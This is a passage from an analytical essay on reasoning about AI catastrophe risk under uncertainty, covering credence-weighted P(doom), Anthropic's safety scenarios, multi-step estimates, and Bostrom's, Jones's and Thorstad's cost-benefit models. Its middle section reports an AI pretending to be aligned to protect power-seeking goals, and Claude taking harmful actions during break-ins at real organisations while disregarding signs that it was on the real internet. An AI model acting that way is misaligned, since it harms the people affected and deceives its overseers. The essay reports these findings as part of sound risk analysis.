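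Grace saw a similar defeatism among people who worried about AI but wouldn't consider slowing it down. She thinks that if Yudkowsky had been as defeatist about the obstacles to alignment in 2005, he would have given up, and there would be no AI safety community.

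## What follows from a small chance that the pessimists are right

Many people think the pessimists are probably wrong but can't rule out that they are right. Someone with this view might give a 10% chance to the pessimists' account of what happens if someone builds superintelligence, and a 90% chance to a more reassuring one. Both accounts then contribute to their overall probability of catastrophe, and an action can be worthwhile mainly because of the account they think is less likely.

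### Dividing belief between two accounts

Let w be a person's credence in the pessimists' account, which leaves 1 − w for the rival account. For any course of action,

P(catastrophe) = w × (the pessimists' figure) + (1 − w) × (the rival figure).

Let w be a person's credence in the pessimists' account. Their estimate of the overall risk must be at least w times the pessimists' figure, because the rival account can't contribute less than zero. Someone who gives 10% credence to an account on which catastrophe is 95% likely must put the overall risk at 9.5% or more, however safe they think AI is if that account is wrong. Choosing w is harder, but this minimum holds for any value.

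The table shows an illustrative case where w is 10%. "More research" means developers keep building AI while many more people work on alignment.

| | Building goes ahead | Halt | More research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk on the pessimists' account | 95% | 10% | 94% |
| Risk on the rival account | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Overall risk | 11.3% | 1.9% | 10.3% |

If building goes ahead, for example, the overall risk is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 2% = 11.3%. The value of w is the same in every column, because a halt doesn't change whether the pessimists are right about superintelligence.

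A halt lowers the overall risk by 9.4 percentage points. Of these, 8.5 come from the pessimists' account (a 10% chance of an 85-point reduction), so about nine-tenths of the benefit depends on an account this person thinks is probably false. More research lowers the risk by one point, 0.9 of which comes from the rival account. This person can therefore support both policies, but the main reason for a halt is that the pessimists might be right, while most of the expected benefit of research comes from the likelier case that they are wrong. If this person planned only for the account they believed, they would think the two policies equally useful, since each lowers the risk on that account by one point.

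The result for research depends on the pessimists' claim that research would hardly help. On the rival account, the extra research roughly halves the odds of catastrophe. If it also halved the odds on the pessimists' account, the risk on that account would fall from 95% to about 90%, and a third of the benefit of research would come from the chance that the pessimists are right.

The table assumes that the halt happens. To do as much good as the research, a campaign would have to raise the probability of a halt by about 11 percentage points, since 11% of 9.4 points is roughly one point.

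People may also doubt that anyone can defend a figure like 10% for w. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that policymakers and risk analysts needn't rely on probabilities alone, and recommends other tools for handling uncertainty. Someone who does use probabilities can at least try a range of them. With the risks in the table, a halt is worth 1.8 points if w is 1% and 17.8 points if w is 20%, while research is worth one point either way, so the halt ranks higher throughout this range.

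### Why the overall figure doesn't show what effort can do

On an account that puts the risk at p, a small improvement in log odds changes the probability in proportion to p(1 − p), the slope of the logistic curve. Someone who isn't sure which account is right has to average this slope across the accounts, weighting each by their credence in it. Let m be the average of p, which is the person's overall probability of catastrophe. The average of p² is m² plus the variance of p, so

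average slope = m − (m² + variance) = m(1 − m) − variance.

Suppose one person thinks the risk is 10% on every account they take seriously. The variance is zero, and the slope is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Another person gives 10% credence to certain doom and 90% to certain safety. Their overall probability is also 10%, but the variance is 0.09, so the average slope is 0.09 − 0.09 = 0. Both would write "10%" on a survey, but the first has a reason to make small improvements and the second should expect them to achieve nothing, because a little more effort can't change an outcome that is certain.

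The illustrative case is closer to the second person's. With an overall risk of 11.3%, m(1 − m) is about 0.100, but the variance between the two accounts is 0.078. Subtracting the variance gives an average slope of 0.022, less than a quarter of the slope implied by the 11.3% alone. Because a variance is never negative, a published P(doom) gives only an upper limit on the average slope.

This formula assumes that effort improves the log odds equally whichever account is correct. It also covers only small improvements, so it doesn't apply to a halt. For someone who gives 10% credence to the view that catastrophe is certain without a halt, a halt that would completely prevent it lowers the probability of catastrophe by ten percentage points.

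Uncertainty can also give a pessimist more reason to act. Someone might be 90% sure that humanity's chance of survival is 0.1%, but give 10% credence to an account on which it is 50%. The average slope is then about 0.026, compared with 0.001 on the pessimistic account alone, and 97% of it comes from the less pessimistic account. One reader of Yudkowsky's April 2022 post used this argument to support actions that would help if one's pessimistic model is wrong and humanity is nearer the middle of the curve.

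### Whether to plan for the worlds one can save

It seems a short step from that argument to assuming that the hopeful account is true. In the MIRI dialogue about trading drones, Amber, the investor, takes this step. If Coral, the security expert, is right about everything, the project will almost certainly fail. Amber therefore suggests assuming that Coral is wrong, since the project could succeed only if she is. When Coral asks if she says this often, Amber answers that she does it whenever winning starts to look unlikely enough. Coral can just about imagine someone doing this once in a lifetime, but calls doing it more than once "sheer madness", because each added unlikely assumption makes the whole set less likely to be true.

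Yudkowsky gave the same warning in the April 2022 post, for compounding and other reasons. He thinks people overrate schemes in a field as unpredictable as AI. If a scheme seemed certain to work even to him, he might give it a 50% chance, and if it seemed to have a 40% chance, he would give it practically none. He also thinks that people who tell themselves "we're all dead anyway if this fails" stop listening to objections, so nobody corrects their plans. He wants people to be ready for any lucky surprise instead of staking everything on a particular one.

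The expected-value reply is that some worlds deserve more attention because people can do more in them. Suppose an action depends on an assumption to which someone gives credence q. If the assumption is true, the action adds G percentage points to the chance of survival, and if it is false, it adds H. The expected gain is

qG + (1 − q)H.

If every available action works only when the same assumption is true, then H is zero for all of them, and the action with the largest G is the best one whatever q is. A person can then choose as if the assumption were true without believing it. A doctor does this when she treats a patient for the one possible disease that has a cure, and she can do so without telling the family that the patient probably has it.

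The shortcut fails if an action does harm when the assumption is false. Suppose we give an assumption 10% credence, and a scheme would add 20 percentage points to the chance of survival if it is true but subtract 5 if it is false. The scheme's expected effect is 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5 points. Someone who considered only the case where the assumption is true would see the 20-point gain and miss the expected loss.

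It also fails when people compare schemes that depend on different assumptions. A scheme that would gain 40 points under an assumption with 1% credence is worth 0.4 points in expectation, while one that would gain 5 points under an assumption with 20% credence is worth 1 point. If the supporters of each scheme take their own assumption for granted, the first scheme looks eight times as good as the second, even though it is worth less.

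Conditioning on success becomes self-deception when it changes what people expect to happen or makes them forget what their plan would do if they are wrong. In the illustrative case, an alignment researcher can reasonably design her work for the rival account, since nine-tenths of the work's expected benefit comes from the possibility that this account is right. She would be deceiving herself if she then described the overall risk as 2% instead of 11.3%.

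In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish says he thinks his card-playing metaphor can avoid this trap. He distinguishes "comfortable improbabilities" from things that have to work if humanity is to avoid extinction. Any viable plan will probably need several things to go right, so he thinks it is legitimate to pick one and work on it, even if the others will probably fail.

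Some arithmetic supports him. If survival requires four independent things, each with a 30% chance, the chance of getting all four is 0.8%. Raising one of the four to 60% doubles the overall chance to 1.6%. If separate groups did this for all four, the overall chance would reach 13%, and no group would have to pretend that the others were going to succeed. But the argument applies only to things that are necessary for survival, and people can easily convince themselves that a plan they like is necessary.

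The comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* show how hard the post's advice is to apply. Ladish admitted that he didn't currently know of any outs and was working on things that outs might require. One commenter noted that an "out" can be that the next few turns go less badly than the player fears. In that case, sensible ordinary play is usually better than a desperate gamble. Another expected that if a hundred people played to their outs without shared leadership, many would work at cross purposes.

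Ladish accepted that his slogan might encourage a few rash, destructive plans, but thought that people drawn to such plans tend to carry them out badly. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The example isn't very reassuring, because the cult did kill people, and such harm is included in the expected-value formula even when the plan fails.

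A safer approach is to prepare for opportunities that may never come. One reader of Yudkowsky's post gave the example of electing a president who thinks clearly about risk. This wouldn't solve alignment, but if scientists later had an urgent warning and a workable plan, such a president would be more likely to listen. Such preparation helps in many possible futures, so it doesn't require betting on one.

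### Anthropic's three scenarios

An organisation can divide its plans among scenarios, just as a person can divide their belief. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three kinds of scenario, which differ in how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In optimistic scenarios, the safety techniques of 2023 are already largely sufficient, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements to train a model to give answers they prefer. The main dangers are then misuse, automation and shifts in international power. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, but a large and focused scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves, so they must not build one.

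Anthropic expects safety research to matter most in intermediate scenarios, which is consistent with the logistic curve. In an optimistic scenario, there is little danger to reduce, so the research mainly lets people benefit from AI sooner. In a pessimistic one, Anthropic would use its research to gather evidence that safety techniques can't prevent disaster, and would raise the alarm so that governments and other institutions could stop dangerous AI. If the situation were slightly less bad, it might instead support a halt while researchers worked together on the problem.

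The illustrative table leaves out this use of research because it lists research and a halt as separate options. Suppose that, on the pessimists' account, the evidence from research made a halt five percentage points more likely. That alone would lower the overall risk by about 0.4 percentage points, four times as much as the research lowers it directly on that account.

Anthropic's work would be most useful in an intermediate scenario, but the company doesn't conclude from this that such a scenario is likely. It warns that a pessimistic scenario may look like an optimistic one until somebody builds very powerful AI, so it thinks people should act as though they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have sufficient evidence that they aren't. An Anthropic employee wrote online that even a roughly 33% chance of the pessimistic scenario would be "absolutely terrifying".

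Anthropic calls this a portfolio approach, but one part can undermine another. The company trains leading AI models, partly because it thinks some safety problems appear only in them. This may be necessary in an intermediate scenario, but in a pessimistic one it helps bring about the systems that nobody should build. Anthropic acknowledges the trade-off and says it must try not to speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. However, it would also have to recognise a pessimistic scenario, and a company that sells AI models has a strong commercial reason to conclude that it isn't in one.

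Evidence since 2023 has made some dangers look less likely without ruling out the bad scenarios. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger describes most current models as pretty well aligned. He still thinks alignment could be about as hard as the Apollo moon programme, and that researchers have seen little evidence against this.

Hubinger revisits the estimates he gave about two years earlier for three dangers. He had put a 5–10% chance on catastrophic trouble from a model's initial training, in which it learns to predict text, and has since lowered this to 1–5%. He had put 10–15% on such trouble from later training that accidentally brings out a misaligned character. Researchers have now seen such characters emerge, but only in forms that are easy to detect, partly because the models write down their bad intentions. His highest estimate, 20–25%,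 was for training AI to pursue long-term goals in the real world, such as running a company. An AI trained this way could learn to seek power and then pretend to be aligned to protect its goals. Hubinger thinks developers have barely begun such training, so the lack of a disaster so far is weak evidence of how dangerous it is.

Jan Leike, also at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that he was more optimistic than he had ever been. Newer models behaved much better in automated audits than those from six months earlier, and simple changes to training had been very effective. But he thinks researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can understand what the models produce. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Hubinger agrees the crucial test will be overseeing systems smarter than people. Better behaviour from weaker models fits an intermediate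 scenario, but it also fits Anthropic's description of the early stages of a pessimistic one.

The clearest recent evidence counts against the most optimistic scenarios. When Anthropic investigated its models' break-ins at real organisations in 2026, it found two recurring faults. Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret signs that it was on the real internet, and it would take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. These faults make it harder to believe that existing techniques are already largely sufficient, though neither shows that control is impossible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is to investigate the incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff.

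### Small estimates from many steps

Some people reach a low overall figure by splitting the path to catastrophe into steps. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 contest essay by Alex Bates (who also posted it under the name Froolow), gives a best estimate of 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AI. It starts from a model by Joe Carlsmith in which six things must all happen, including alignment being hard and misaligned systems gaining enough power to disempower humanity.

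Forty-two people interested in AI risk gave a probability for each of the six steps. Fourteen of them considered themselves experts, at least marginally. Bates then had a computer choose one person's answer at random for each step and multiply the six answers. He repeated this 5,000 times to produce a spread of synthetic forecasts. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used the same method in 2018 to explain why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilisations.

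A single low answer has a large effect in this method. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even a 100% answer on the last step can't raise that. Without allowing for the spread of opinion, Bates got a risk of 18.7%. Slightly more than half of his synthetic forecasts were below 3%, and around 5% were at 50% or higher. He got the 1.6% by taking the geometric mean of the forecasts' odds and converting it to a probability.

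Critics objected to treating this as the risk of catastrophe. One commenter asked what meaning of probability would justify taking a geometric mean across possible worlds. In the illustrative case, averaging the log odds of 95% and 2%, with weights of 10% and 90%, gives a risk of 3.9%. But someone with those credences faces a risk of 11.3%, and 3.9% is far below even the 9.5% floor. A geometric mean can be a reasonable way to combine forecasts from several people, but it doesn't give the chance of catastrophe for someone who assigns each account a probability of being true.

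Another critic thought Bates had shown too little about the actual risk because he had assumed that the model's six steps were right. Catastrophe might happen in a way the model leaves out, which would raise the estimate. Bates agreed that he had treated the structure as fixed, and later showed that changing it can also lower the estimate. When he allowed the solution to alignment and the catastrophe to come in either order, the estimated risk fell by about a third.

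Choosing each step from a different person also breaks any link between one person's answers. Suppose one respondent gives 90% at every step and another gives 50%. Multiplying each person's answers gives forecasts of 53% and 1.6%, which average 27%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, the average falls to 12%. Bates's results were probably not distorted this much, because his respondents' overall estimates roughly matched what he got by multiplying the steps. But it is a reason for caution about the share of synthetic forecasts at either extreme.

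Bates's practical advice is more convincing than the 1.6% figure. If the risk is either very low or very high, finding out which is valuable, and he urged funders to spend more on this. He found that the most useful question was whether people could contain a misaligned AI once it had some resources. Non-experts put the chance of containing it at about 50%, while the experts put it at about 25%.

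The blogger Bentham's Bulldog also multiplied the probabilities of several steps, in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and got a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, lists the blogger's five ways of avoiding this outcome. Each percentage is conditional on the failure of the ways listed above it.

| What might prevent catastrophe | Bentham's Bulldog's estimate |
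|---|---|
| People never build AI that could seize power | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes the AI safe enough | 70% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% |
| People see a near miss and shut the AI down | 60% |
| The AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% |

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%. Harms accuses him of what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy", which can make almost anything look unlikely. People list many steps, give each a moderate probability, and forget that the same outcome may come about in other ways. They also don't adjust the probabilities of later steps enough when they assume the earlier ones went badly. For instance, if ordinary training and better methods had both failed, one should probably trust the developers less to notice a near miss.

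Harms shows that the same mistake can also exaggerate the danger, for example if someone guesses a 1% risk from superintelligence for each year of a century and combines the guesses. Bentham's Bulldog knows about the fallacy and replies that he did allow for the earlier steps. His 2.6% also excludes catastrophic misuse, which he gives an 8% chance. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) criticises layered models of AI risk on related grounds. He argues that when people have no reason to favour one answer over another, the dependence between layers makes doom more likely than it first appears.

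The floor gives another way to check the estimate. Bentham's Bulldog's own figures imply a 7.2% risk if people build the AI and nobody shuts it down. Someone with that estimate can give at most about 7.6% credence to an account on which the risk would be 95%. He would therefore have to defend being at least about 92% sure that the pessimists are wrong.

The 2.6% estimate from Bentham's Bulldog also depends heavily on what people do. If nobody developed better alignment methods or shut down a dangerous AI, the same figures would give a risk of about 22%. Harms complains that people hide this effect inside a single number when they say their P(doom) is low because humanity might stop. Despite his low estimate, Bentham's Bulldog still calls the situation "very dire". He thinks misaligned superintelligence is more likely than a car accident to kill his readers, and he encourages them to look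 for jobs in alignment.

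## How much precaution a given probability justifies

In the illustrative case, someone who gave the pessimists' account 10% credence could expect a halt to lower the risk of catastrophe by 9.4 percentage points. They might still not want one, because a halt would delay or prevent whatever good superintelligence could do. Other precautions require sacrifices too, since money spent on safety research can't be spent on hospitals. A few economists and philosophers have built models that weigh reductions in risk against such sacrifices. The models' results differ a lot, partly because they include different people's interests.

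### Bostrom on how long to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He has written about existential risk since 2001, usually with future generations in mind, but here he takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. All of them will eventually die, and about 170,000 people die every day.

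He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Compared with never launching it, a launch raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

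which is true for any x below 97%. Even at a 95% risk, people could expect 5% of 1,400 years, or 70 years, which is more than 40. Most of this result comes from the medical assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

People could also launch later, once safety work has lowered the risk. Let m₀ be today's yearly death rate, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Let p be the current risk from launching, and suppose that waiting lowers it at a proportional rate r per year. Another year of waiting then reduces the chance of catastrophe by about rp. But each person has a chance m₀ of dying during that year, which costs them a long life only if the launch would have succeeded. By Bostrom's equations, waiting is worthwhile as long as

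rp > m₀(1 − p) − m₁.

The last term includes, as a benefit, the year people live while they wait. If the risk is 20%, for example, waiting another year has to reduce it by about 1.9 percentage points to be worthwhile.

Rearranging the inequality shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If it starts at p₀, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

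or zero if this is negative. The table shows the best delay for several starting risks and rates of progress.

| Risk if launched now | Waiting doesn't lower it | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | none | 31.4 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

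Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years instead of 31.4. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader who recalculated the table identified this as a misprint.

The best length of delay depends at least as much on how readily action lowers the risk as on how high the risk is. If waiting achieves nothing, it is pointless even at a 95% risk. If waiting lowers the risk very quickly, a year or two is enough. Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily. So pessimists who think that more research of the present kind would barely help can't use this model to support a long halt for that research. They would have to put the risk above 97%, in which case people should never launch, or expect something else to improve during the halt, as Yudkowsky and Soares do when they hope for smarter people.

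Even with the same view of AI risk, the best delay also depends on how people value time. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year. In the table, the best delay is zero, but it becomes 29 years if people discount the future by 3% a year. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay drops back to zero. It rises to 4.4 years if people also value each extra year less the more years they already have. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers.

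In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest once developers have the finished system and can test it. On that assumption, the best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years. Christiano instead advises slowing down now, before anyone has a dangerous system that others could steal. Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, exempting armies could move AI development into secret military projects.

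Commenters mostly objected that Bostrom left out future generations. One pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view.

Even a small concern for future generations can justify a much longer delay, according to a calculation by the reader who found the misprint. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay for people now alive is eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they accepted 10% less, or 1,008 years, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6%.

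The same reader also noticed that the model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. The gamble looks even worse to anyone who cares at all about humanity continuing, because it will probably leave no survivors. Bostrom answered that his simplest model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that he didn't mean to call a 97% risk acceptable.

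### Jones on how much to spend

American policymakers value a life at about $10 million when they decide, for instance, whether a safety rule is worth its cost. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this figure to a 1% risk of death from AI. Avoiding that risk is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. This is more than a year's GDP per person, so if the risk is spread over two decades, avoiding it could justify spending about 5% of GDP every year. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

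However, $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and the right amount to spend depends on how much the spending would reduce it. At $10 million per life, another dollar per person is worth spending only if it lowers each person's risk of death by more than one in ten million. Suppose the risk is 10%, but spending $1,000 per person would lower it by only a thousandth of a percentage point. That reduction is worth $100 per person, less than it costs. If the risk is only 1% but the same $1,000 would halve it, the benefit is $50,000 per person. A smaller risk can therefore justify much more spending than a larger one if it is easier to reduce.

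*preventing the terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter, reports the best level of spending on reducing the risk in several cases of Jones's full model. In one case it is about four times what the United States spends on defence. With half the risk, it is 8.3% of GDP a year. If spending can remove only 20% of the risk instead of half, it is 5.9%. It rises to 29.5% if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren.

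Jones is more confident that spending should be large than about the exact amount, which he told Gilson (2026) he couldn't give. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even without counting the benefits to future generations. For the United States, 1% would be around $300 billion a year.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley make a similar case about catastrophes in general. Longtermists, who think our effects on the distant future matter most, often argue for preventing catastrophes on the grounds that an enormous number of people could live later. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base their policies on this argument, because it would also demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on prevention than governments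 do now.

Jones and Bostrom can both be right about people now alive, because spending on safety doesn't by itself delay any cures that superintelligence might bring, whereas a halt does. Someone who counts only existing people and accepts Bostrom's medical assumption could want governments to spend hundreds of billions on safety and still oppose a long halt. The strongest case for a long halt therefore depends on counting future generations, or on doubting how much existing people would gain from superintelligence.

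Such doubts are reasonable, because people might get some of the same benefits in other ways. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends Jones's earlier model, which weighs economic growth from AI against the risk of extinction. Houlden finds that the case for accepting a high risk is weaker if the economy can also grow without advanced AI. Bostrom similarly says that an effective anti-ageing treatment developed without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait.

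### Thorstad on why a high risk needn't make prevention worth more

It seems obvious that people should do more about a danger the more likely it is. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that this can be wrong once all future generations count. David Thorstad, a philosopher, starts from a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human existence has the same value v, and each brings the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

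v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If humanity survives this century, it gains the value of the century itself and has the same prospects again afterwards. Surviving is therefore worth

v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves the later risks alone. The chance of survival rises by fr, so the action is worth

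fr × v/r = fv.

The risk cancels out because when it is high, cutting it by a tenth raises the chance of survival by more, but the future being protected will probably end sooner. If r is 20%, survival is worth five centuries, and cutting the risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, which is worth 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v. If r is 2%, survival is worth 50 centuries, but the same cut raises the chance by only 0.2 points, which is again worth 0.1v.

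High risk seems to weaken the case for prevention even more if people can reduce the risk by a fixed number of percentage points. A reduction of a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.001 × v/r, which is 0.5v if the risk is 0.2% but only 0.005v if it is 20%.

The same happens if effort adds a fixed amount k to the log odds of survival, as in the logistic model. When k is small, the risk r falls by about kr(1 − r), so f is k(1 − r) and the action is worth k(1 − r)v. Someone who puts the risk at 90% every century should then value the effort a ninth as much as someone who puts it at 10%.

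These values are limited but can still be enormous. If ten billion people are alive throughout a century, v is a trillion years of human life, and 0.1v is 100 billion years. Thorstad is arguing against the view that preventing extinction is astronomically more valuable than anything else. His example is an action that lowers this century's risk by a trillionth. With the same assumed population, that would be worth about one year of one person's life, and he thinks that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

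### What a safer future changes

The simple model assumes that the risk never falls. Many people who think it is high now, including Ord, believe that humanity is in a "time of perils" and will be much safer if it gets through. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops permanently to a much lower level s. The safe period is worth V = v(1 − s)/s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

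fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹V.

The second part is the extra chance of reaching the safe period multiplied by what that period is worth. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01% per century, the action is worth 160 centuries of human life, compared with a tenth of a century in the simple model. If the later risk is 1% per century, the value falls to 1.6 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the value is about three centuries even with a later risk of 0.01%, because humanity will probably not survive the other 19.

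A high risk can now make prevention more valuable. If the dangerous period lasts only one century, the second part of the formula is frV, which rises in proportion to r. Cutting a 90% risk by a tenth is then worth about nine times as much as cutting a 10% risk by a tenth. If the period lasts N centuries, the second part is largest when r is 1/N, so for two centuries, cutting the risk is most valuable when it is 50%.

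But if effort changes the log odds by a fixed amount, f is again smaller for pessimists. For a one-century danger, the second part becomes kr(1 − r)V, which is largest when r is 50%. A halt would be a larger step. Ruth thinks it would lower the risk from 90% to 5%, so for her f is about 94%.

Thorstad doubts that a safe period is coming. People who think the risk is high now usually blame new technology, and later technology will probably be more powerful. He doesn't think any of the usual hopes, that humanity will become wiser, that richer societies will spend more on safety, or that people will spread to other planets, would lower the risk nearly enough. For example, a colony on Mars might survive an asteroid that hit the Earth, but pessimists mostly worry about dangers that people create. He repeats his challenge in *High risk, low reward* (2023).

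However, Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority that could manage the other risks. Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence could help to prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. If so, surviving the arrival of superintelligence might be most of what humanity has to do, and the one-century formula would be a better guide than the simple model. A halt would complicate this, because people would still face the other risks without a superintelligence's help. Thorstad's argument therefore shows that a high P(doom) isn't enough to make prevention extremely valuable, and that pessimists about AI also have to say what happens after a catastrophe is averted. It doesn't show that they should care less about preventing one.

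### Pascal's mugging

The risks considered so far have been between 1% and 99%, but if V is large enough, the same arithmetic can make a far smaller probability seem decisive. In 2007 Yudkowsky described a stranger who threatens to use magical powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people unless given five dollars. The story is known as Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is a good reason to believe in God.

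The victim thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying, and might put the chance that the threat is real at one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵). But if the stranger threatens 10²⁰ people, the expected toll from refusing is 100,000 deaths. If the victim lowers the probability, the stranger can name a bigger number. One reply is that the probability should fall at least as fast as the number of people threatened rises, but it isn't obvious that each zero the stranger adds must make the threat at least ten times less likely.

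Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the view that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, however small, a large enough finite prize would make a gamble with that probability of winning better than the certain benefit. Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value has to accept this.

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard it is to avoid fanaticism. They imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. This seems an excellent trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and will almost certainly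 die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory has at least one unattractive feature. Under a reckless theory, the final ticket is worth taking. Under a timid theory, one of the trades is not worth making, because a tiny extra risk is unacceptable however much better the prize becomes. Under any other theory, every trade is worth making but the first ticket is still better than the last, so A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

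Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that the alternatives are worse than fanaticism. He objects that if additional value matters less and less as the total grows, whether a gamble is worthwhile depends on how much value the world already contains, including how good people's lives were in ancient Egypt. It seems absurd that someone deciding between two charities should need to know this. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism can prefer one option while knowing that they would prefer the other whatever they learned about some distant civilisation.

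These are strong objections, but they don't make the mugger's offer any easier to accept. A person can reasonably be unsure whether to follow expected value at probabilities as low as one in 10²¹, so a case for precaution is better if it doesn't depend on the answer.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The most direct way to resist the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that every decision has some probability below which a rational person may ignore an outcome, though he doesn't set the same threshold for all decisions. He reasons that practical decisions never require infinite precision. A carpenter cuts a shelf to the nearest millimetre, for example, and it would be a mistake to demand more.

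Bradley Monton defends a similar rule in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Gambles with tiny chances of success may have a high average payoff over an enormous number of attempts, but each of us has only one life, and someone who kept taking such gambles would almost certainly lose them all. Monton thinks people may set their own threshold within reason, and sets his at about one in two quadrillion. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold 200 billion times higher, one in 10,000, which was roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day.

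Petra Kosonen has found several problems with rules for ignoring probabilities below some threshold. One is that the size of a probability depends on how people divide up the possibilities. A 1% chance of catastrophe is well above anyone's threshold, but it consists of many more specific possibilities, such as a catastrophe that begins in a particular second. Each of these could be below the threshold, so a person who ignored them one by one would ignore the whole 1%. Defenders of such rules need a principled way to decide which possibilities to group together.

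The rule can also permit plainly worse choices. If two options are identical except that one has an extra one-in-a-quintillion chance of killing somebody, a person who treats that chance as zero has no reason to avoid the riskier option. They could use tiny probabilities to break ties, but they would still choose the riskier option if it were one cent cheaper.

Kosonen also argues that people who ignore tiny probabilities are open to money pumps, which are series of trades that leave a person worse off for certain. Suppose someone ignores risks below one in a million and judges each trade separately. They would accept a penny to take on a 0.9-in-a-million risk of death, and then another penny to take on a second such risk. The combined risk of 1.8 in a million is above their threshold, so they might pay $10 to get rid of it. They are then back where they started, but $9.98 poorer. They could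 avoid this by considering the trades together, but they would need to know in advance which trades belong together.

### Which probability is tiny here

Critics sometimes compare worrying about AI to giving in to Pascal's mugger. In a 2013 LessWrong post, *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager Is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky rejected any argument for reducing existential risk, including risk from AI, that multiplies a tiny probability by a huge impact. He thought the world faced several dangers with a sizeable chance of deciding its future, so anyone worried about a very unlikely danger should turn to a likelier one instead.

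Most people who have thought about it don't consider the probability that the pessimists are right to be tiny. About half of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something comparable. Even a 1% credence in the pessimists' account is 100 times Buffon's threshold and trillions of times Monton's. Governments and companies that could bring about a halt or pay for safety research can also have large effects on the risk, so their decisions are much more like buying fire insurance than like paying the mugger.

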